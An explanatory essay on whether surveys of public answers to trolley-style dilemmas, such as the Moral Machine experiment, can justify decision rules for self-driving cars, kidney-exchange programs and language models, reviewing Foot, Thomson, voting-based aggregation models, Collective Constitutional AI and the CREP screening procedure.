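# Can Public Answers to Trolley Problems Set the Rules for AI Decisions?

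## Sacrificial dilemmas and the step from a survey to a rule

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person, or a few, would prevent greater harm to others. The best-known example is the trolley problem, a set of imaginary cases about a runaway trolley that philosophers devised to test moral principles and psychologists later used in experiments. A self-driving car may have to hit either one person or several, and someone must decide beforehand which it will hit. Some researchers have recently proposed asking the public whom to sacrifice and learning a rule from the answers. The Moral Machine website has gathered millions of such answers. Whether they can supply a rule depends partly on facts about the people who gave them and partly on what we can justifiably infer from those facts.

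### The trolley cases

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. She compared two cases in which a man can save five people at the expense of one. In the first, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for a crime, and he can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it onto a track where five men are working or a track where one man is. Foot assumed that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, and that most of us are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man. She asked why we judge the two cases differently.

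Foot's answer distinguishes two kinds of duty. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, and a positive duty, which is generally weaker, is a duty to bring them aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he has only negative duties to weigh and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to inflict an injury to bring aid. Foot applied the same distinction to medicine. Doctors may not kill a man to use his body, but they may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose rather than to one who needs all of it, because that choice is between aiding some patients and aiding another.

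The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die attractive but too simple. She replaced the driver with a passer-by who can throw a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, yet Thomson thought that he too may turn the trolley. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and the principle cannot explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs. In another of her cases, the only way to save the five is to shove a fat man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Lillehammer, in the volume *The Trolley Problem*, traces this case to a paper of 1976. Everybody she asked said that one may not shove him. Thomson suggested that the passer-by makes an existing threat to five people threaten one instead,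 by a means (turning a trolley) that infringes nobody's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if the trolley then misses him.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website responded to the switch, the footbridge and an intermediate case in which the side track loops back and the body of the one workman stops the trolley. On average across countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one at the switch, 72 per cent on the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young men with a college education, so the order is more reliable than the percentages. Still, about half were in favour of the shove, whereas Thomson, who asked people informally, found nobody who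 was. The order may be enough for a philosopher who wants to explain why the cases differ, but someone writing a rule needs to know whether it should permit the shove, and 51 per cent is a poor guide to that.

### What a utilitarian answer shows

In this literature, a utilitarian response means choosing or approving the option that harms the fewest people, and a deontological response means refusing to harm someone even though more people would live. The names come from moral theory, where utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, counting everybody's welfare equally. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. The labels describe only a person's answer, so someone who turns the trolley isn't necessarily a utilitarian.

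Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that people don't need a theory to approve of flipping the switch, because ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and lets one rule yield to another in an emergency. Utilitarians differ in holding that they must always do the most good they can and may not favour their own child over a stranger. A person can divert the trolley without accepting either demand. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, therefore built a questionnaire that measures willingness to sacrifice someone separately from impartial concern for everyone.

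An experiment in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) supports him on the demand to do the most good. Sheskin and Baumard divided a hundred American online respondents into two groups. In the first, 70 per cent said it was acceptable to turn the trolley from five people to one. The second group was asked whether it was required, and only 36 per cent said yes. A general reluctance to call anything required does not explain the low figure, since 92 per cent in a second experiment said it was required to turn the trolley on to an empty track. In a third, only 28 per cent found it acceptable to turn the trolley from one person to another, though a strict utilitarian would have no objection.

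Some people may even give the utilitarian answer out of something closer to indifference. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, agree that the answers do not show which theory a person holds. Conway adds that people with psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices than others do, yet care less about outcomes when researchers vary whether the harm does any good. This matters for anyone who hopes to learn a rule from the answers, because two people who agree about the switch case for different reasons may well disagree about the next case, and a yes or no does not record the reason.

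### From one choice to a rule

Thomson's passer-by decides once, on the spot, but the makers of a machine need a decision rule, a procedure fixed in advance for picking an option in every case the machine may meet. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) point out in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that makers need this rule even if such a dilemma never arises. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that the philosopher Frances Kamm had already imagined a driverless ambulance in 1996. Its makers must program it either always to put speed first when it carries a dying patient, even if it will crash into pedestrians on the way, or never to do so.

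Cars are the usual example. A car may face the same choice as Foot's driver, except that one of the possible victims is its own passenger. The problem also arises in kidney-matching programs, which find swaps among patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. There are not enough kidneys for everyone, so a rule that favours the young, or that favours the largest number of transplants over the patient who is hardest to match, determines who keeps waiting and perhaps dies. This case is at the edge of what counts as a sacrificial dilemma, because the program injures nobody. In Foot's terms, the choice is between aiding some people and aiding others, as it is for the doctors with the scarce drug.

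A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, often only gives advice. A hospital manager might ask it which of two wards should get the last ventilators. The model's developers train it on many examples and on people's ratings of its replies, rather than writing an answer to each such question. Whatever rule it follows comes from this training, and perhaps nobody can state that rule.

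Survey answers have to be interpreted differently when they are used to set a rule in advance. A passer-by can think that he may turn the trolley but need not, and then do either. A car's makers have to decide beforehand whether it will swerve or stay on course in a given situation. If most people regard the sacrifice as acceptable and few regard it as required, as Sheskin and Baumard's figures suggest, then public opinion is compatible with both a rule that the car always swerves and a rule that it never does. The rule will also apply to the people who chose it. Thomson's listeners had no reason to expect that they would ever stand on the side track, whereas anyone who answers a survey about cars may later ride in one or step out in front of one.

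### Five questions about one sacrifice

Suppose ten pedestrians stumble into the road ahead of a self-driving car, too close for it to stop. It can either run them down or swerve into a concrete wall and kill its one passenger. A researcher can ask at least five different questions about this case. A father who takes his daughter to school by car every morning might answer them as follows, without contradicting himself.

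1. *Is it right for the car to turn into the wall?* Yes. Ten deaths are worse than one.
2. *Would you do it?* Imagine him as a remote operator, with a stranger in the car, which will turn only if he presses a button. No. He thinks that pressing it would be right and doubts that he could bring himself to kill someone.
3. *Should other people's cars do it?* Yes. He is often on foot himself, and so is everyone he knows.
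4. *Would you use a car that might do it to you?* No, and least of all with his daughter in the next seat.
5. *Should the law require it?* No. He expects that people would refuse to buy such cars and go on driving the old ones, which crash more often.

Bonnefon and colleagues asked online respondents versions of every question except the one about the button, and the answers diverged in much this way. A designer who knew only what the father thinks is right would build a utilitarian car, programmed to minimise deaths, while one who knew only what he would buy would build a protective car, programmed to protect its passengers whatever the harm to others. Neither designer has obviously misunderstood him.

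### Two gaps that look alike

The father's answers contain two gaps that are easy to confuse. The self-other gap is the difference between the rule people approve for everyone and the rule they want when they or their family may be the victims. He shows it when he approves of the utilitarian car but will not ride in it. The judgement-choice gap is the difference between what people call acceptable and what they would do, or actually do, when the decision is theirs. He shows it when he leaves the button alone, although he is in no danger.

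The common claim that people endorse utilitarian harm but reject it for themselves is ambiguous, because "for themselves" can mean that they refuse to suffer the harm or that they refuse to inflict it. People's choices can also be more utilitarian than their judgements, contrary to what the claim suggests. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013), 240 students answered both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about the same dilemmas. The probability of a utilitarian answer was higher for what they would do (0.51) than for what was acceptable (0.43), so some students were ready to do what they had called unacceptable. When the victim was a parent, a child or a sibling, the order was reversed, with 0.30 for choice and 0.38 for judgement.

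These choices were hypothetical, so they cannot show what the students would actually do. But the reversal matters because a close relative on the track gives the agent something to lose, and people may hold back because of that potential loss rather than because they are the agent. A researcher who asks drivers whether they would steer into a wall and die also has trouble separating these explanations, because the driver is both agent and victim. The self-other gap can arise even when respondents decide nothing, and it is not limited to passengers. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, had people answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that what they wanted the car to do depended strongly on their role.

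Thomson came to think, roughly, that a person who will not bear a risk loses the right to approve it for others. In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) sets out and disputes the argument by which Thomson, in 2008, withdrew her earlier verdict on the switch. Part of the argument is that a passer-by who would not turn the trolley on himself, if he could, cannot decently regard himself as entitled to make the workman die, and so may not turn it on the workman. Shaver accepts that such a person may have a flawed character but denies that anything follows about the act. A president who dodged the draft when young may be in no position to impose one decently, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. This seems right, and if it is, the father's refusal to ride in the utilitarian car does not undermine his judgement about it, although he still will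 not buy it from the manufacturer.

### The inference from answers to a rule

Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from a survey to a machine's rule needs five steps.

1. **The answers report a preference.** What people tick expresses something they value, and is not an effect of the wording or a guess at what the researcher wants.
2. **The preference is stable.** The same people would give the same answer next month, or to the same case in other words.
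3. **The preference has authority.** That people prefer a machine to act in a certain way is a good reason for it to act in that way.
4. **Many preferences combine into one.** Some method of aggregation turns the conflicting answers of many people into a single ranking or rule, and there is a reason to use that method rather than another.
5. **The result extends to new cases.** A rule that fits the cases in the survey also gives acceptable results in cases that nobody was asked about.

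Survey answers can support a rule for a machine only if they report a preference, the preference lasts, and the answers can be combined. Experiments can test the first two conditions. There is already some reason to doubt that the preference lasts, because Thomson changed her mind about the switch case after thinking about it for longer than any survey respondent had. Combining the answers is partly a mathematical problem.

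No number of survey answers will establish their authority to set rules. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects that engineers who score a program by its agreement with survey answers are using those answers as a proxy for moral facts, and so move from what people think to what a machine ought to do. He considers the reply that there are no moral facts and that social acceptability is the most anyone can measure. He grants that a survey would then be the correct tool, but says researchers should admit that they are measuring opinion and stop presenting the result as ethics.

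The claim of authority can also rest on different grounds. The public may be a good judge of right and wrong, or people may be entitled to a say in rules that could kill them, however well they judge. Public opinion may also matter only because a car can't save lives if nobody will ride in it. Which question is relevant depends on the ground chosen. The father's answers favour the utilitarian car if he is an authority on what is right, but not if what counts is the law he would vote for or the car he would use.

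Researchers hold three views on whether public answers should set the rule. Some think designers should learn the rule from the public, because people have to live with these machines and no expert has a better claim to decide. Others would use public answers only after screening them for prejudice, confusion and ignorance of the facts. Still others think designers should not derive the rule from surveys at all, because a majority's preferences do not settle what a machine may do to the person it sacrifices.

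## The case for learning the rule from the public

People can support learning the rule from the public without thinking the public is especially wise. The case usually starts with an engineer who has to program a machine and finds no authority to consult. Supporters then give four reasons for asking the public: philosophers disagree with one another, a machine will follow some rule anyway, people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, and a rule they reject may keep a safer technology off the road.

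### Why ask the public?

Philosophers still disagree about which theory of ethics is correct, so nobody can program a car with the correct one. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They ask how society could agree on the truth "when even ethicists cannot", and propose combining people's opinions instead. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, add that moral theories are too vague to run on a computer. For example, a machine required to minimise harm might calculate that killing all humans would do so in the long run.

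Disagreement among philosophers is a reason not to impose one theory, but the public disagrees too, so polling them needs a further justification. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may give a morally better system than using any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most people share.

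Engineers cannot avoid the problem by leaving ethics out of the program. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a car's vision system, which estimates how likely a patch of the image is to show different things. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance of empty street and a 40 per cent chance of a dog. The usual program picks the more likely label, street. But if mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the label "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the car should act as if there were a dog. Always picking the more likely label treats every mistake as equally bad, including mistaking a pedestrian for the road, and few people would defend that valuation.

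Chan and colleagues therefore asked the public how bad each confusion would be and collected 5,045 proposals between June 2019 and November 2020. People who answered as passengers rated the confusions differently from people who answered as others on the road, and the difference affected how reliably the system detected pedestrians close to the car. The researchers neither recommend nor advise against using the public's ratings.

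The same holds for ordinary driving. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) imagine that conventional cars kill 100 people, of whom 80 are passengers and 20 are cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each cut the deaths to 20, but 15 passengers and five cyclists would die under the first, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under the second. Someone has to choose between the programs even if no single crash involves a dilemma, since the difference can come from how much room the car leaves when it passes a cyclist.

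The argument from democratic legitimacy concerns who should choose the rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the developers of language models "should not be the sole deciders" of how the models behave. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and program it in. He thinks these principles should come from a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Someone who loses a fair vote on whether cars should protect their passengers has a reason to accept the result even if he still thinks it mistaken, because his opinion counted as much as anyone else's. He would not have that reason if the manufacturer's engineers had made the decision themselves.

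This argument requires that the people who answer be those the rule puts at risk, and that each have an equal voice. They should presumably also know that they are helping to make a rule. A website that anyone can visit out of curiosity does not obviously meet these conditions, no matter how many people visit it.

The remaining reason is practical. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, write that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work "would be useless" if citizens disagreed with it and refused the cars. In 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of utilitarian cars but preferred not to ride in them, which suggests that the worry is real. If self-driving cars prevent most crashes, a somewhat worse rule that people accept could save more lives than a better one that leads them to keep driving their old cars. But this argument gives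 the public something closer to a veto than to authority, because a regulator who accepts it needs to know which rules people will tolerate and may choose freely among those.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put it online in June 2016, and after press coverage made it popular, they translated it from English into nine other languages. By the time of the 2018 article, visitors from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Anyone who came across the site could play, and the researchers did not draw a sample. Some 490,000 visitors also filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves.

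Each screen shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The visitor clicks on one of two outcomes, in which the car either stays on course or swerves. Staying on course is certain to kill one group of one to five characters and spare another, and swerving does the reverse. The twenty characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor cannot answer that the groups should have equal chances, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format makes people appear to want lives treated unequally.

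The scenarios vary nine features. Six describe the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three, which vary at random in every scenario, are whether the car must swerve to spare a given group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has thirteen scenarios, two for each of the six character features and one entirely random. There are about 26 million possible scenarios.

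Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to separate the effects of the features. Political scientists use the same method to learn which traits voters like in a candidate, by showing them invented candidates with randomly assigned traits. In the scenarios about age, for example, younger characters are always on one side and older ones on the other, but chance decides which of them are passengers or are crossing on a red light. Over millions of scenarios, the two groups therefore face a similar mixture of circumstances. The average effect of age is the difference between how often visitors spared the young and how often they spared the old.

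That difference was 0.49. Since every visitor had to spare one side, the young survived in about three cases out of four. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, which means visitors stayed on course in roughly 53 decisions out of a hundred. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over large people, and executives over the homeless. When a single character faced a single adult, visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than to spare an ordinary man or woman.

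An effect of 0.49 is an average over many different scenarios, so a programmer can't infer from it whether one child should outweigh three pensioners. The effect sizes also depend on the mix of scenarios. In the article's supplement, Awad and colleagues mention some later scenarios with similar characters on both sides, such as men against men. They expected that giving these equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species but leave the effect of numbers unchanged. The near tie between saving the young and saving more lives is therefore partly a product of the study's design.

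To compare countries, the researchers scored each of the 130 with at least a hundred respondents on the nine preferences and grouped those with similar scores, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern respondents also cared less than others about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and the fit. Respondents in countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries favoured the rich more strongly.

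These patterns match what other surveys have found about the same cultures, which is some evidence that the clicks were not random. They also make a single rule for the world harder to defend. Within a country, respondents' traits mattered little. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women's preference was stronger.

### What its makers claimed for policy

The 2018 article is mostly cautious. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive, because the visitors selected themselves, and that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They offer the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for discussion, which policymakers may reject. They compare the preferences with the rules that a German government commission published in 2017, the only official guidelines at the time. The commission put human life above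 animal life, as the visitors did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also forbade any distinction by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues do not call the commission wrong, but they say that a government which refuses to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect an outcry the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult.

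In the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues go further and agree with the critics that experts, not a referendum, should settle such questions. Experts can use public answers to inform their decisions, anticipate opposition or break a tie when they cannot agree, but the answers alone are not enough to program a car. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, Awad warns that the results are "not meant to instruct car programmers or regulators" and calls the preference for people of higher status troubling.

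The 2018 article closes with a bolder proposal, that people decide as a community what is right or wrong and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Both positions are understandable in researchers who wanted to start a public debate, but they support different uses of the data. If a commission uses the answers only as advice, it matters little that the sample is unrepresentative or that an average hides the hard cases. Building the answers into a car requires a model that covers every case, and three members of the Moral Machine team helped to build one.

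### A car that takes a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of the site's choices, made by 1,303,778 visitors. Their four-step system is meant for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what it should do.

1. **Collect choices.** Each person compares pairs of outcomes, as visitors to the Moral Machine do.
2. **Fit a model to each voter.** From these choices the system estimates how much weight the person gives to each feature.
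3. **Merge the models.** The system averages the weights of all the voters, which engineers can do long before the car is on the road.
4. **Vote on the new case.** When a dilemma arises, the system uses the merged model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and picks the winner.

The second step rests on a formula for utility, a number that represents how much a voter prefers an outcome. Each outcome is a list of features, written x₁, x₂ and so on, and each voter has a weight β for every feature:

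u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + random variation

The random part is included because people do not always answer similar questions alike. It follows a bell curve of fixed width, so if one outcome's average utility exceeds another's by d, the voter in the model chooses the first with probability Φ(d), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d. That probability is 50 per cent when d is 0 and about 84 per cent when d is 1. The program searches for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

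Using a "utility" function does not make the model utilitarian, since such a function can also represent someone who cares about a patient's past misbehaviour (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*). But the model does restrict which moral views it can represent. Because its terms add up, a child's death has the same weight whether the child is in the car or on the crossing. The features that Noothigattu and colleagues used also leave out whether the car swerves or stays. The model therefore cannot distinguish a visitor who always let the car go straight on from one who clicked at random, although the first may hold a firm view about killing and letting die, the distinction that troubled Foot and Thomson.

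To see how the steps fit together, suppose that only two features matter, the number of people who die and the number of children among them. The car will kill two adults if it stays on course or one child if it swerves. The weights below are invented, and they are negative because every death makes an outcome worse.

| Voter | Weight per death | Extra weight per child | Utility of staying | Utility of swerving | Chance of choosing to swerve |
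|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.4 | 73% |
| Ben | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | 66% |
| Cleo | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.6 | −2.8 | 1% |
| Merged model | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.8 | 34% |

For Ana, the death of one child has a utility of −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4, which is better than the −2.0 for two adults, so she will probably swerve. Ben will probably swerve too, and Cleo will almost certainly stay. The merged model gives staying the higher utility, so the car stays and kills the two adults.

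Two of the three voters would probably have swerved, so a simple majority vote would probably have chosen swerving. Cleo outweighs the others because her consistent choices gave her large weights. The model treats consistency as strength of feeling. One defense is that nearly indifferent voters lose little when the decision goes against them, but nobody asked the voters how strongly they felt. Staying would still win, by about 53 per cent to 47, if the system skipped the merging and split each voter's ballot according to the chances in the last column.

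For the fourth step, the designers needed a voting rule, a method for picking a winner from many rankings. Plurality picks the outcome with the most first places, the Borda count gives each outcome points for its place in each ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an outcome beats head to head. These rules can pick different winners from the same ballots when there are three or more outcomes, as there may well be for a car. Noothigattu and colleagues did not want to defend one rule against the rest, so they considered every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never makes an outcome lose because voters rank it higher. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

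They then proved that, in the merged model, all such rules accept the outcome with the highest average utility as the winner. If outcome A has a higher average utility than B, the model predicts that any ranking with A above B is held by at least as many voters as the same ranking with the two exchanged, so a rule that meets the conditions will not elect B and reject A. The car can therefore skip the election and compute one score for each outcome, which takes almost no time. The theorem applies only to the merged model, in which voting cycles cannot arise, and not to ballots that real people might cast.

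The published accuracy figures measure how often the merged model picks the same winner as a full vote among the individual models. They agreed 98.2 per cent of the time in 3,000 test cases with two outcomes each, and 95.1 per cent of the time with ten outcomes, so the merging loses little. The researchers could not check whether the individual models predicted the visitors' votes correctly, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on a new case.

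The individual models may be unreliable, because the average visitor made only about 14 choices and the system had to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, the system picked the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 88.2 per cent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over so many voters, and cite later work that improved the predictions by sharing information between models. They also describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food, in which the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

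The charity's version also fits the argument from legitimacy better. Its voters had a stake in the outcome, whereas most visitors to the Moral Machine had come to a website built to study how people think. In the 2018 analysis, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every visitor counts equally, each country's influence on the result is proportional to how popular the site was there.

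### Breaking ties between patients

Kidney exchanges already use weights chosen by people. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set them in an ad hoc and opaque way. To see whether ordinary people could supply the weights, the researchers ran surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay.

They began by asking which facts about a patient should count. Each of 100 people named four attributes that a country's kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Among the attributes people thought should count, 80 answers named age, 53 named behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, and 44 named other aspects of health. The next most common answer was whether the patient had dependants, with 18. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

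A second group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight kinds of patient. They chose the young, light-drinking, otherwise healthy patient in 94.0 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old patient with a history of cancer and heavy drinking in 6.4 per cent.

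To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues gave each kind of patient a score, p, so that the chance of people preferring patient i to patient j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The favourite scored 1 and the runner-up, who differed only in having had cancer, scored about 0.24, so the model predicts that people will choose the favourite over the runner-up about 81 per cent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues object that such a score measures how often people prefer a patient, not how much good a transplant would do. Even if people choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, saving the young one is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

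The objection is less serious because the program never lets the scores outweigh a life. It first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, and only then uses the scores to choose among the sets of swaps that reach that number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two others have type B and donors of type A. Either of the two can swap with the first, and the other must wait. An ordinary program picks one arbitrarily, whereas this one picks the patient with the higher score. The researchers never let two favoured patients displace three others, because they had not asked anyone about such a trade.

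They compared the two programs in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62 per cent of patients overall. The ordinary program matched about the same share of every kind of patient, while the new one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. When they replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed, which largely answers the objection about what the scores measure. Nearly all the difference in match rates was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

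Even as a tie-breaker, the weights made a large difference to whether these patients got a kidney. Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights, and would give everyone making the judgments expert advice, for example about the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission.

### Principles for a language model

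A developer cannot ask the public about every question a language model may receive, so Huang and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic, asked for general principles instead. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these picks become training data. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and for the experiment the researchers replaced it with one from the public.

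The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex, income and region, and left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants learned that their answers would help write rules for a chatbot. On Polis, an online consultation platform, they voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant suggestions and offensive material.

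A statement needed support from both of two opinion groups, not just a majority of participants, to get into the constitution. The software sorted participants into the groups by their patterns of opinion, estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If everyone in the first group agrees but only 30 per cent of the second does, the score is 0.30, however large the first group is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement scoring 0.72 would have just missed it.

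About half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its principles.

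The argument from legitimacy supports this project more than the others, because its sample was roughly representative and the participants knew what they were voting for. The project also provides the least guidance on sacrifice. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and respectful, but that doesn't settle a sacrificial dilemma, in which two acceptable principles conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants how to trade one principle off against another and left this to the model. A hospital manager who asked the public's model which ward should get the last ventilators would get an answer that no participant had voted on.

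### What the respondents were asked to decide

The projects asked the public different questions, and none exactly matches any of the five the father answered about the car and the concrete wall.

| Project | What people had to decide | Nearest of the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, and the voting system built on it | What a self-driving car should do | Is it right? To some extent also: should other people's cars do it? |
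| Freedman and colleagues, first survey | What a country's kidney policy ought to consider | Should the law require it? |
| Freedman and colleagues, second survey | Which patient should get a kidney, if you were responsible | Is it right? To some extent also: would you do it? |
| Huang and colleagues | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Should other people's machines do it? |

The argument from adoption depends on whether people would use a machine that might sacrifice them, and nobody in these projects had to answer that question. The Moral Machine's scenarios involved strangers and did not vary how the visitor was related to the characters, so its 40 million decisions are poor evidence of which cars people would accept. They are more direct evidence of what people think is right. But supporters who use them that way have to claim that the public is a good judge of what is right,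 which the arguments from legitimacy and adoption did not require.

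## The case for using public answers only after screening them

Some ethicists treat survey answers as evidence about what a machine should do. They think whoever writes the rule should consider the answers but include a preference only if it holds up under examination, because the people surveyed may have been prejudiced, confused or badly informed.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) gives the most detailed version of this view. It sets out a procedure for turning public preferences into policy and tries it on the results of the Moral Machine. Guy Kahane, one of the three philosophers who wrote it, also argued that people can approve of turning the trolley without being utilitarians.

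Proponents of screening begin by rejecting two simpler policies. The first is to program cars with whatever the public prefers most strongly, but a strong preference may still be a prejudice. Although the Moral Machine never asked visitors whether a car should spare members of their own ethnic group, smaller studies with trolley cases have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. If the website had asked, it would probably have recorded such a preference, and no number of visitors sharing it would have justified building it into a car. The strength of preferences also varies from place to place. In the Southern cluster of countries, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young, so a regulator there who adopted only the strongest few preferences might program cars to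 spare high-status people.

The other simple policy is to ignore the public and apply a moral theory, but philosophers disagree, as Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out. Even in the switch case, some deontologists forbid diverting the trolley, which utilitarians require, and a strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. An official free to choose among these theories can pick the one that suits him. Moral theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases, and Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that a change of wording sways philosophers too. If intuitions count at all, Savulescu and colleagues see no reason to count only those of a few unusual people. They add that an intuition found in many cultures has some claim to be correct, unless bias explains it, and that in a democracy it counts in a policy's favour that it agrees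 with public opinion.

### From attitudes to policy in four steps

The procedure adapts the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares his considered judgements about particular cases with his general principles and revises one or the other until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues use the public's judgements instead of one person's, and call their four-step version Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, or CREP.

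1. Gather attitudes. Surveys reach large numbers of people, and citizens' juries, small groups that discuss a question in depth, can show what lies behind the answers.
2. Remove answers that reflect bias or error. The sample has to represent the population. Respondents must understand the facts and have time to think, and their answers should not change with their mood, the order of the questions or an irrelevant change of wording.
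3. Compare what remains with several ethical theories. The deliberators, who may include officials, lawyers, scientists, ethicists and lay people, ask whether a good reason lies behind each preference.
4. Adopt what coheres. A widely held preference that most of the theories support has a strong claim to shape the policy. One that most or all reasonable theories reject has no claim, however popular it is.

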